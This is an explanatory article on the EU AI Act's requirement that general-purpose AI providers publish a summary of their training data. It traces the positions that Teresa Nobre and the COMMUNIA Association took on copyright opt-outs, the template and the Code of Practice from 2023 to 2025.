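# Teresa Nobre and COMMUNIA on the AI Act's public summary of training data

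## The duty to summarise training data and Teresa Nobre's part in the debate

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Providers train them on very large collections of text, images and other material. Much of that material is under copyright, and outsiders usually know little about where it came from.

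The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, drew up the template that every summary must follow. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to act against providers that publish no summary. The European Commission puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

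Campaigners were arguing over the summary long before it became compulsory. The COMMUNIA Association for the Public Domain, a Brussels-based group whose Legal Director is Teresa Nobre, is one of them. It wants narrower copyright and thinks developers should be free to train on most published works without asking, provided they meet certain conditions. People outside a company cannot check whether it meets those conditions without knowing something about its training data.

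### The text-and-data-mining exception

Training involves copying, and EU copyright law gives rightholders control over almost every kind of copy, including temporary ones. In the United States, developers defend such copying as fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. EU law has no equivalent, so anyone who copies a work without permission must rely on a specific exception. The most important exceptions for AI are in Articles 3 and 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), commonly known as the Copyright Directive.

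Both articles permit text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Whether this covers training generative models is a question of interpretation. COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* argued that it clearly does, because machine learning relies heavily on correlations in the training data. Recital 105 of the AI Act supports that reading by describing mining as a technique that developers may use extensively to retrieve and analyse training content. The reading is still open to dispute, and COMMUNIA (2025) was concerned, among other things, that a draft European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI from mid-2025 challenged the Act's interpretation.

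Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, museums and archives, to mine works for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids such mining is unenforceable. Companies under commercial control generally cannot use Article 3, so they depend on Article 4, which anyone can use for any purpose. The Commission's original proposal contained only the research exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a legal commentary, the Dutch delegation in the Council proposed a wider, optional exception, and the European Parliament then succeeded in making it mandatory.

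A developer who relies on Article 4 must have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription or because the work is freely available on the open web. A developer who bypasses a paywall has no lawful access and so cannot rely on the exception. Article 4 lets developers keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

The exception also no longer applies if the rightholder has opted out. Under Article 4(3), rightholders may expressly reserve the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For content on the public web, that means a reservation that software can read, for instance in a file's metadata or a website's terms and conditions. From then on, a commercial developer needs the rightholder's permission to mine the work.

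The Wolters Kluwer commentary criticises the opt-out for leaving commercial miners "at the mercy of the content owners" and putting European developers at a disadvantage against American ones. COMMUNIA regards the opt-out rule as a fair balance. Its main argument is that if developers needed permission first, they could not lawfully use the many works whose rightholders no longer actively manage them, or never did, because nobody would answer the request.

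The opt-out is harder to use than it sounds. The best-known signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which parts of the site to leave alone. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) lists several objections to using it this way. Only a site's operator can write the file, and the operator is often not the rightholder. The file offers no way to exclude every crawler that collects material for a particular use, such as AI training. It is also of limited help for music and film, which are mostly not distributed over the open web.

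COMMUNIA holds that an opt-out should oblige a provider to leave the work out of the datasets for new models, but not to make an existing model "unlearn" it, which COMMUNIA considers technically infeasible. On that view, whether a provider has respected an opt-out depends partly on dates that only the provider knows.

Suppose a magazine has a photographer's pictures on its website and adds an opt-out in March. In June a company releases an image model. The photographer may suspect that her pictures are in the training data, but she cannot tell whether the company copied them in February, before the opt-out, or in April. She also cannot tell whether the copies came from the magazine, from another site that had reposted them without the opt-out, or from a dataset that somebody else had compiled. Her legal position could differ in each case. Testing the finished model is unlikely to give her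 the answer, since an image in her style is weak evidence of where a training copy came from or when it was made.

A defender of the exception therefore has reason to want disclosure. COMMUNIA said in November 2023 that a transparency duty would let creators assess whether developers had scraped their works from lawful sources and whether they had respected opt-outs. The policy paper adds that creators who know whether and how developers use their works can make an informed choice about opting out.

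### What Article 53 requires

The AI Act leaves the exception unchanged but adds duties for providers. The European Commission's consolidated text lists four of them in Article 53(1). Under points (a) and (b), providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build the model into their own systems. Copyright campaigners care mostly about the other two, points (c) and (d).

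Point (c) requires providers to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, the policy must serve to "identify and comply with, including through state-of-the-art technologies," any opt-out under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive.

Point (d) requires providers to write and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used to train the model, following a template that the AI Office supplies.

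In Margoni and King's (2026) reading, these duties are deliberately designed to give sensitive information to a few recipients in confidence and information essential to public accountability to everyone. This division is awkward for someone trying to enforce an opt-out, because a provider decides in its copyright policy which signals its crawlers will obey, and point (c) does not require it to publish that policy. Point (d) requires it to publish only a description of the training content. In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA identified the summary as the Act's only public disclosure measure in this area. It hoped that the Code, a voluntary instrument for showing compliance, would add others.

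The phrase "sufficiently detailed" doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Most of the guidance is in Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and help lawyers interpret them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reproduces it in full. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets and confidential business information. Its purpose is to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights". For example, a provider could list the main data collections and explain its other sources in a narrative. The template should be simple and effective, and allow providers to write the summary in narrative form.

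A provider that wants to disclose little can point to trade secrets and the recital's warning against technical detail, while a rightholder can reply that a summary too general to support a claim fails the purpose set out in the same recital. The recital sets no threshold for how much detail is enough, which left the AI Office considerable discretion in drafting the template. In its notice, the Commission took the view that providers need not disclose details of the specific works in their training data, since that would go beyond a "summary".

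The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright or any other right protects it. COMMUNIA had wanted this breadth partly because, as it pointed out in its post on the political deal of December 2023, a duty limited to copyrighted data would force developers to work out first which of their materials copyright could protect. The wider scope also fits the range of users the Commission expects. Besides rightholders, the Commission mentions in its notice individuals with data protection rights, companies that want to assess how diverse a model's training data is, and researchers who study a model's limitations.

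Open-source providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data if their model falls within the scope of the Act. Article 53(2) exempts many of them from the documentation duties in points (a) and (b), but not from the duties in points (c) and (d).

The AI Office checks whether providers have met these duties, but it does not decide whether they have infringed copyright. Recital 108 rules out a work-by-work assessment of training data and leaves copyright enforcement to existing law. In practice, rightholders must bring their own claims, and the summary may be the first evidence they have.

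In January 2024, the French government proposed that a third party should handle rightholders' requests to developers, which came close to treating the summary as something only rightholders need to see. COMMUNIA's *AI Act* (2024) gives two main reasons for rejecting the idea. Researchers, policymakers and the wider public also need to know what went into a model if they are to understand and regulate it. In addition, nearly everyone who publishes anything online is a rightholder, so an intermediary could have to deal with almost everybody. On trade secrets, COMMUNIA compared the summary to the ingredients on a bottle of Coca-Cola, which the company has to print without giving away the recipe. The analogy is fair for the names of datasets, although a provider might answer that its choice of sources is itself a large part of the recipe.

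### COMMUNIA and Nobre

COMMUNIA grew out of a European network rather than a trade body or a rightholders' group.

The Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, coordinated the European Thematic Network on the Digital Public Domain from 2007 to 2011. Several of the network's most active members founded COMMUNIA as an association under Belgian law in 2012. According to its *Members* page, COMMUNIA's members are activists, researchers and practitioners from universities and civil society organisations in the EU and the US. Its organisational members include Wikimedia Europe, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Internet Archive.

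The association's stated mission is to "foster, strengthen and enrich the Public Domain", meaning works that anyone may use because copyright does not restrict them. It pursues this through policy work and strategic litigation. COMMUNIA (2015) explained that it wants to limit exclusive copyrights to a sensible scope, not abolish them. It takes the same approach to AI training. COMMUNIA's *Using Copyrighted Works for Teaching the Machine* (2023) introduced the policy paper on 26 April 2023. The paper's two recommendations are that the EU keep the mining exceptions with their opt-out and require developers of generative models to be open about their training data.

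Nobre is a lawyer who worked on copyright exceptions before she turned to AI. An older profile, Education International's *Teresa Nobre*, describes her as an attorney in Lisbon and legal lead of Creative Commons Portugal, and lists research projects on copyright and education from 2014 to 2017. COMMUNIA called her its Legal Director in July 2025, and its own *Teresa Nobre* profile gives the same title. She represents the association at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, and her responsibilities include COMMUNIA's strategic litigation.

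It is harder to establish how much of COMMUNIA's argument about the summary is Nobre's own. She is the named respondent in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), the submission of 16 September 2024 that addressed the template. She is also named on the association's responses to the first draft of the Code of Practice (COMMUNIA, 2024) and the second (COMMUNIA, 2025). She therefore spoke for the association in its dealings with the AI Office, but she may not have written every answer, and the positions in those forms are COMMUNIA's.

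The same caution applies to most of the blog posts. The texts of the policy paper, the 2023 posts on the negotiations and the posts on earlier drafts of the Code name no individual author. COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) is a joint text with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. Nobre has signed articles on related subjects. The four on Wolters Kluwer's *Teresa Nobre* page deal with library licensing, a Spanish proposal on collective licences for AI development, and copyright policy at the World Intellectual Property Organization.

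The exception is COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which the association credited to Nobre when it shared the post on Bluesky on 22 July 2025. In it she treats openness about training data as a matter for the template and openness about compliance with opt-outs as a matter for the Code. She calls the final Code a "missed opportunity" because it contains no commitment to disclose opt-out compliance publicly. She thinks such disclosure would support the opt-out system more effectively than a summary of the training data alone. The photographer, for example, might learn from a summary that a company had scraped the magazine's website, but she would still need to know which signals the company's crawler obeyed, and from what date.

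## COMMUNIA's positions in the 2023 negotiations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add rules on generative AI to a bill already well advanced. COMMUNIA published its policy paper in April 2023, while the European Parliament was drafting those rules.

In the paper, COMMUNIA asked the EU to make providers of generative models disclose all the materials they train on, copyrighted or not, "in a reasonable and proportionate manner". It said this should let anyone check whether a developer had followed the copyright rules, and let creators find out which of their works the developer had used and how, which would help them in negotiations. COMMUNIA did not explain what a proportionate disclosure would look like. Creators can learn which of their works are in a dataset only if something close to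 a full inventory exists, and later that year COMMUNIA argued against making developers publish one.

The Parliament's negotiators had a narrower duty in mind. In May 2023, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais examined a leaked draft in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The draft required providers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of "training data protected under copyright law". The position the Parliament adopted on 14 June also required the summary to be "sufficiently detailed". The amendment, which is on EUR-Lex, applied to "foundation models", then the term for general-purpose models, if they were meant to generate content such as text, images, audio or video.

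### Objections to the Parliament's text

The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, then began trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they settle a law's final text. In a blog post from the start of the trilogues, COMMUNIA called the Parliament's amendment an encouraging step but criticised its scope and wording.

COMMUNIA objected to the scope because a developer would first have to work out which of its materials copyright protects. Copyright arises without registration. Quintais pointed out on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that the threshold of originality is low, copyright and its ownership are fragmented by territory, and records of who owns what are poor. A developer that has crawled millions of web pages cannot easily tell whether a two-line product description is original enough for protection, or whether the person who took an old photograph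 died long enough ago for the rights to have expired.

In its post of 7 November, COMMUNIA warned that a phrase as vague as "sufficiently detailed" could create legal uncertainty for everyone involved.

COMMUNIA also rejected requiring a complete list of the training data. It considered listing every entry unworkable because there was too much data. Developers also lack much of the information they would need for such a list, because nobody has published the author, the owner or even the title of most works online. COMMUNIA claimed that this level of detail would bring "no additional benefits" for checking whether a developer had respected opt-outs and had lawful access.

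That last claim is doubtful. Quintais described a website called HaveIBeenTrained, through which creators could remove their work from the training set of a forthcoming version of the image model Stable Diffusion. According to the company behind the site, creators had removed more than a billion artworks by late April 2023. Quintais noted that opting out effectively depends largely on training datasets being public. For the photographer in the earlier example, the address of each copied image and the date of copying would be far more useful than the name of a website. COMMUNIA's case is strong for authors and titles, which developers often don't have, but weaker for web addresses, which a crawler needs to fetch anything.

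In its first post on the trilogues, COMMUNIA suggested that the right form of disclosure depends on how open the dataset is. A developer that uses a public dataset could probably comply by naming it, even if the dataset contains little information about individual works. COMMUNIA was more worried about companies such as OpenAI that disclosed nothing. It wanted the law to force them to publish some documentation and to show that they had not used works whose rightsholders had opted out.

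### Nobre's podcast and the joint statement

COMMUNIA's *We need to talk about AI and transparency!*, published on 6 October 2023, summarises what Nobre said in a 20-minute podcast episode. She argued that secrecy about training makes it impossible to tell whether developers respect opt-outs, and called for more openness about copyright in general. COMMUNIA has long wanted a database of copyrighted works, which would help manage opt-outs and could supply some of the missing information about authors and owners. The discussion ended with a call for the European Commission to issue guidance on opt-outs and lead technical discussions, with an independent third party running the dialogue between the two sides.

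The summary doesn't mention the Parliament's amendment, so it shows what Nobre thought about opt-outs but not how far she shaped COMMUNIA's drafting proposals. COMMUNIA's *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives indirect evidence. Nobre was responsible for analysing legal texts and drafting legislative proposals, while Justus Dreyling, the Policy Director, oversaw policy work and Leander Nielbock, a Policy Advisor, dealt directly with decision-makers in Brussels. She probably contributed to the proposals, but the report doesn't credit them to anyone.

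On 23 October, the day before a trilogue meeting, COMMUNIA published its joint statement with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. COMMUNIA's website lists no other signatories, but the introduction to Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) refers to "additional organizations" without naming them, so there may have been others.

Spain then held the presidency of the Council and negotiated on behalf of the member states. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Spain was sceptical about the Parliament's plan to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted data. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the presidency proposed three tiers of rules, with the lowest imposing certain transparency requirements on all foundation models.

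The signatories welcomed the presidency's interest in transparency, especially a proposal that developers disclose the copyright policies they followed during training. They wanted disclosure to extend beyond copyrighted data, opposed requiring a list of every item, and asked the lawmakers to clarify what a detailed summary would contain. They also asked for lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies, non-commercial developers and models built with free and open-source software. They feared that otherwise only a few large companies could afford to develop AI.

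### The November alternative

The presidency's next draft contained two copyright duties, which Paul Keller of Open Future, a COMMUNIA member organisation, quoted in *Generative AI and copyright* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Providers would have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of "the content used to train the model or system", along with information on their internal copyright policy. They would also have to show that they had taken adequate measures to comply with EU copyright law, especially the opt-out.

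In its 7 November post, COMMUNIA praised the presidency for dropping the restriction to copyrighted material. It also liked the idea of public information on copyright policies, since creators could then see which methods of opting out a developer respects. It still objected to "sufficiently detailed summary", and this time it proposed a replacement. Developers would have to provide "a detailed explanation of their compliance policy", including:

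- a list of the websites and other sources "from which the training data has been reproduced and extracted"
- a list of the machine-readable opt-out protocols or techniques "that they have complied with during the data gathering process"

COMMUNIA wanted the Act to task an independent and accountable body with developing these requirements and deciding how detailed the information must be. The body would be either the AI Board, which the Council favoured, or the AI Office, which the Parliament favoured.

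Outsiders can check lists like these more easily than a general description, because they can see whether a website is included. The photographer could have learned whether the company had taken material from the magazine's site and whether it honoured the type of opt-out the magazine used. She would still not have known whether the company copied her pictures before or after the opt-out, because COMMUNIA did not ask for dates. A later proposal by Quintais comes closer to filling this gap. According to a summary of his paper by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, providers would describe their data collections, their sources and the period of use.

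COMMUNIA's alternative also left the length of the list of websites to the new authority. A crawler may visit millions of sites, and the authority would have decided whether a provider had to name all of them or only the largest. The alternative's advantage over the presidency's draft was that the law itself would have guaranteed both lists, whatever the authority decided about the details.

### What the December deal contained

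The copyright provisions were nearly lost in a broader dispute over how to regulate foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies these models, reported on 1 December that the dispute had stalled negotiations. The Parliament insisted on binding requirements, whereas France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal obligations. Keller had warned that the transparency rules could be lost along with everything else on foundation models.

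The presidency's compromise of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contained both copyright provisions in nearly their final form. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Ten days later COMMUNIA, relying on leaked versions, concluded that the deal struck "a good balance between what is technically feasible and what is legally necessary". The deal met most of COMMUNIA's requests only in part.

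| COMMUNIA's request | Outcome in the deal |
|---|---|
| Cover all training data | The summary covers all content used for training |
| Replace "sufficiently detailed summary" | The phrase stayed |
| List websites and other sources | No list in the article itself; a recital suggests naming the main data collections and describing other sources |
| Publish the opt-out protocols honoured | Providers must have a copyright policy, with no duty to publish it |
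| Let an independent body set the level of detail | The AI Office, part of the Commission, provides a template |
| Lighter duties for small, non-commercial and open-source developers | No such relief from the summary |

COMMUNIA was pleased about the copyright policy and presented it as the kind of obligation it had suggested in November. However, COMMUNIA had wanted developers to release a list of the opt-out protocols they complied with, and the deal only obliges them to adopt a policy. Under the presidency's earlier draft, information about that policy would have been public. The covering note of 28 November still mentions publishing a summary of "training data and copyright policies", but the attached article only requires providers to "put in place" a policy. COMMUNIA's December post does not comment on this change, although COMMUNIA had praised public information about opt-outs six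 weeks earlier.

COMMUNIA's influence on the result is also hard to judge. COMMUNIA wrote in its December post that lawmakers "listened to our calls" to cover all training data, and in its annual report that the final text contains language that "corresponds to our demands". It lobbied policymakers together with Open Future, so some influence is plausible. But Quintais had questioned special treatment for copyrighted data in May, and Spain also had reservations. The joint statement shows that a proposal to disclose copyright policies was already under discussion in October, before COMMUNIA published its alternative. The texts establish that COMMUNIA and the lawmakers ended up with similar positions on several points, but not who persuaded whom.

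### Whether a template settles the level of detail

COMMUNIA softened its criticism of "sufficiently detailed" because of the template. It wrote that a template drawn up by an independent and accountable body "could alleviate some of the vagueness and potential confusion". Keller went further in Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023), arguing that the recital on the summary had largely removed the concern that the duty might demand too much detail and effort from providers. He also thought high-level descriptions should be enough for outsiders to determine whether a provider had used lawfully accessible sources.

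That reassures providers more than creators. A provider can give a high-level description of part of its data as "publicly available web pages", but readers cannot tell from this whether the provider bypassed a paywall or ignored an opt-out.

A template gives every provider the same questions, which makes the duty more predictable and the summaries easier to compare. It does not guarantee that the questions are good, because the deal set no minimum content. The AI Office could ask for thousands of website names or for a few sentences. Allowing narrative answers also gives providers discretion, since two of them could answer the same question at very different lengths.

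The presidency's compromise made the division of work even less clear, because voluntary codes of practice were also meant to address "the adequate level of detail" of the summary. COMMUNIA had hoped for an independent arbiter and, in its December post, treated the AI Office as one, although the presidency's note placed the office inside the Commission. Once the template existed, it could reduce uncertainty about how to comply, but the lawmakers had left the Commission to settle how much the public should learn.

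### Training abroad and closed datasets

COMMUNIA had a legal reservation about the copyright policy requirement. A recital in the leaked text extended it to any provider placing a model on the EU market, regardless of where the copying for training took place. COMMUNIA understood why the EU would want the same requirements for every model sold there, but copyright law is territorial, and the copying happens before the model reaches the European market. If a company trains a model in the United States under a fair-use defence and later offers it in France, it is unclear how EU copyright rules could govern the earlier copying without an international agreement.

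Keller saw the same difficulty but still thought the recital necessary, because developers can train a model far from where people use it. He acknowledged that it could look like an attempt to extend copyright rules through a law on a different subject, and that it might not be feasible. The recital's stated aim was to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards elsewhere. Quintais (2025) was still analysing the issue a year and a half after the negotiations, in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. The objection is much weaker against the summary, because a company can describe its training data without settling which country's law governed the copying.

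COMMUNIA's other reservation concerned datasets that nobody outside the company can inspect. It wanted "conditional access" to them through a data trust, an intermediary that would let people examine the data to check legal compliance. It had raised the idea in its first post on the trilogues, as something developers might do voluntarily, and returned to it in December because the deal contained no such provision. A data trust could give the photographer an answer about her own pictures without making the company publish its whole dataset.

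COMMUNIA did not say who would run the trust, who could apply for access or what they could search for. The question of access is awkward because COMMUNIA later objected to the French plan for an intermediary. COMMUNIA wanted the trust to supplement public disclosure, not replace it, but a trust open to every rightholder would face the same flood of requests as the French intermediary.

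## Proposals for the template and for disclosure of opt-out compliance

The template did not yet exist when the AI Act became law in the summer of 2024. The European AI Office consulted on it from 30 July to 18 September and received about 430 responses, according to its *Template for summary of training data* (2025). COMMUNIA sent its answers on 16 September, with Nobre as the named respondent. The form allowed 700 characters per answer, roughly a hundred words, so COMMUNIA stated its requests briefly and gave few reasons. It added some detail in a blog post the next day.

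### The September 2024 submission

For every stage of training, COMMUNIA wanted the summary to list "the primary data collections or sets used" and to describe the other sources. If a company names a public image collection, a photographer can look for her pictures in it and a researcher can study its contents, whereas people can learn only whom to ask from the name of a private dataset. People worried about their personal data may also be able to search a public dataset for their own names. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, point out that researchers have built search indexes for some large training collections that find names, addresses and phone numbers.

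Covering every stage of training matters because companies often use different data in later stages. Otherwise, a company could describe its web crawl in full and never mention that it had fine-tuned the model on its customers' conversations. With a complete summary, a customer would at least know that the company had used conversations from that product, though not whether it had used hers.

For scraped data, COMMUNIA asked for "a weighted list of the top domains". It did not define "weighted", but presumably the list would show how much each website contributed. A researcher could then see whether a few news sites or one language dominated the data, and someone who had posted on a health forum could check whether the forum was a major source. The photographer would probably find the magazine if it was large, but she would be less likely to find her own portfolio site. Its absence from the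 list would not prove that the crawler had skipped it.

For licensed data, COMMUNIA wanted providers to indicate whether the licence was exclusive. This would mainly help other developers, who would learn whether they could still license the same material. COMMUNIA also wanted information about the licensor, which would help the photographer more. If the magazine had licensed its archive to the company, she could check whether her contract allowed the magazine to include her pictures.

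In the blog post, COMMUNIA also asked for the date when the provider collected data from each source and the cut-off date after which it no longer took new opt-outs into account. These would fill much of the gap in the November 2023 proposal, which asked for neither. COMMUNIA thought the cut-off should be the day training starts. Suppose the company copied the photographer's pictures in February, she opted out in March, and training began in April. On COMMUNIA's view, the company should have removed the pictures before training, even though she had not yet opted out when it copied them. The cut-off date could matter more to her than the date of copying.

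COMMUNIA's last request was that companies running an AI system built on their own model, and filtering its output to prevent copyright infringement, explain in the summary how they protect users' freedom of expression and right to information. Filters recognise protected content well but cannot assess context, so they often block lawful quotations and parodies. COMMUNIA cited Nobre's May 2024 report on Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which deals with similar filtering on platforms that host users' uploads. The concern is reasonable, but an output filter is not training content, so the request doesn't fit Article 53(1)(d) well.

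### The Open Future and Mozilla blueprint

COMMUNIA linked to the paper *Sufficiently detailed* in both of its answers on what the summary should contain. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future was the lead author, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and Paul Keller of Open Future contributed. They published it in June 2024 with a draft template attached.

Their main argument is that copyright is only one of the interests the summary should serve. People need information about training data to exercise their data protection rights, and researchers need it to replicate experiments and look for bias. Companies that build on a model can test it better if they know what data it was trained on. Warso and colleagues also mention consumer protection, children's rights and fair competition. COMMUNIA made the argument more briefly, telling the AI Office that freedom of expression, research rights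 and privacy also justify access to the information.

COMMUNIA took most of its specific requests from the blueprint, including the dataset list, the coverage of all training stages, the weighted list of domains and the question about exclusive licences. The blueprint is more precise about domains, calling for the top 5 percent or 100,000 for each type of data, such as text or images. It does not specify which figure applies when they differ. For a crawl of ten million domains, 5 percent would be 500,000.

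The blueprint's list of disclosures is also much longer than the one in COMMUNIA's answers. It includes each dataset's share of the total, the languages it contains, any ethical review, how the company recruited the people who labelled the data, and the criteria it used to filter out unwanted material. COMMUNIA had little space and linked to the full blueprint, so it may have supported these items without repeating them. Its shorter list is easier to defend, however. Given Recital 107's warning against technical detail, a company could fairly object that its filtering metrics and sampling methods belong in the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities.

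### The dispute over trade secrets

The consultation form also asked what information a provider would be justified in withholding. COMMUNIA did not name any. It replied that trade secrets and business confidentiality "should not be used to prevent the disclosure" of anything it had asked for, and gave no argument for this.

Warso and colleagues accept that some information deserves protection, but argue that trade secrecy should not be a blanket excuse when people have legitimate reasons to know about the data. They add that secrecy can harm competition, because it helps large companies secure preferential licensing deals and makes it harder for smaller ones to find good sources of data. A large provider could answer that trade secret law is meant to let companies keep valuable sources from competitors.

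The AI Office summarised the providers' case in January 2025, when it presented its outline of the template. Providers said that overly detailed disclosure could create security vulnerabilities or damage their competitive position, and they wanted a broad interpretation of trade secrets. They opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of the data, and specific ways of processing it.

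AI companies used to disclose more about their training data. The legal scholar Adam Buick describes the change at OpenAI in *Copyright and AI training data* (2025). For GPT-3 in 2020, the company named its main sources, including a filtered version of the Common Crawl web archive, two book datasets and English Wikipedia. For GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed only that it had used publicly available and licensed data, citing competition and safety. Buick sees some merit in both reasons but notes that many observers suspect the main motive is to avoid copyright claims. He concludes that companies should not decide alone what to disclose, since they have an interest in keeping the data secret.

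The AI Office's summary made COMMUNIA and the providers look further apart than they were. It grouped rightholders with non-governmental organisations and attributed to them a demand for "work-by-work disclosure", which COMMUNIA had opposed since 2023. The providers' trade secret argument is weak for dataset names, which reveal little about how a company built its model. It is stronger for the weights in the list of domains, which would reveal part of the composition that providers wanted to protect. Providers may also have promised the other party to a licence not to disclose its terms.

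The AI Office said that providers should disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe", much like COMMUNIA's comparison with a bottle of Coca-Cola a year earlier. Both sides could accept that wording because it doesn't specify whether the proportions should be disclosed as part of the ingredients or kept secret as part of the recipe. A possible compromise is to follow food labels, which list ingredients in order of weight, usually without exact amounts. A provider could similarly rank its top domains without giving percentages.

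### Opt-out compliance in the drafts of the Code

In its September blog post, COMMUNIA proposed that the summary itself describe how a provider identifies and respects opt-outs. Once work on the Code of Practice began, COMMUNIA pursued this disclosure mainly through the Code. Independent experts drafted the Code in four versions, with Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard leading the work on copyright.

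The first draft of the Code of Practice came out on 14 November 2024. Its copyright rules covered only the copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c), as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) noted. The draft did include a transparency measure, with separate provisions on public information about opt-out compliance, the names of crawlers, and the documentation of data sources. COMMUNIA objected in its 28 November response, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), that this measure had no connection to the training-data summary or the template. It said it could not assess the provision on data sources until it had seen the template. It repeated the criticism in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

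This complaint matters in practice because the photographer needs both kinds of information. If the magazine had put its opt-out in the images' metadata and the company's policy was to honour only robots.txt, she would have grounds for a complaint only if the summary also showed that the company had scraped the site. The AI Office made it hard to discuss the two together because its survey on the draft excluded questions about the summary.

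The second draft, of 19 December, required providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy and, in a separate measure, information on how they comply with opt-outs. COMMUNIA wanted to merge the two into one public disclosure duty with a minimum content. It proposed this in its response of 15 January 2025, COMMUNIA's *WG 1* (2025), which again names Nobre, and publicised it in February in COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Providers would have to publish:

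- a list of the "piracy websites" they exclude from crawling
- a list of all the crawlers they use
- a list of the other opt-out solutions they honour, and since when

The list of crawlers is useful because website operators normally need a crawler's name to block it through robots.txt. With the name, the magazine could also search its server logs for past visits. COMMUNIA noticed that one of the draft's performance indicators covered only "new or modified" crawlers, and only in the internal policy. It asked that the public summary give the name and purpose of every crawler.

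The dates would help settle disputes about past crawling. If the magazine adopted a metadata opt-out in March and the company began honouring that type of opt-out in May, a crawler that visited in April would probably have ignored it. The photographer would still need evidence that the crawler copied her pictures in April, but she would know which period to check.

The list of piracy sites would show whether a provider had avoided obvious sources of unlawful copies. It would not help much with ordinary reposting, since a fan page that copies a few of the photographer's pictures is unlikely to be on a piracy list.

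*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), released on 11 March, took the opposite approach and only encouraged providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. On opt-outs, providers would take "reasonable measures" to let affected rightholders obtain information, "for example by making public such information". A provider could therefore have answered requests one by one instead of publishing the information. That would have suited a large publisher with a legal department better than a photographer, who may not know which companies to ask. It would also have given researchers nothing, because the commitment applied only to affected rightholders.

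COMMUNIA criticised the change in its post on the third draft. It thought the second draft had been far from satisfactory but had met some of rightholders' needs without burdening providers excessively. It also pointed out that the AI Office can decide what the template contains, while the Code can only go as far as providers are willing to sign. COMMUNIA had asked for the most useful information on opt-outs to be included in the Code.

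A coalition of authors, performers and other rightholders rejected the draft altogether, writing in the *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI* that "we cannot support it". The publishers' association STM shared the statement on its website.

### The final Code and Nobre's verdict

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Nobre responded on 21 July, three days before the Commission adopted the template, so she compared the Code with the summary as the Act describes it. She welcomed one important change from earlier drafts, which had required full compliance only with robots.txt and "best efforts" for other opt-outs. The final version also commits providers to comply with other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

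Nobre was disappointed by the Code's rules on transparency. In her reading, the final version kept the third draft's approach, "leaving behind all public disclosure commitments". She therefore called the Code a "missed opportunity" and ranked opt-out disclosure above the training-data summary.

Her reading is right about the copyright policy but hard to reconcile with the text on opt-outs. The final version of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) dropped the words "for example", which had made publication only one option among several. Providers now commit to inform rightholders about their crawlers and opt-out measures "by making public such information", and to offer automatic notice of updates, for instance through a web feed. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* likewise states that signatories "must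 also publish" this information.

| Version | Information on opt-out compliance | Summary of the copyright policy |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Providers commit to publish it | Providers commit to publish it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Providers help rightholders obtain it; publication is an example | Publication encouraged |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Providers commit to publish it | Publication encouraged |

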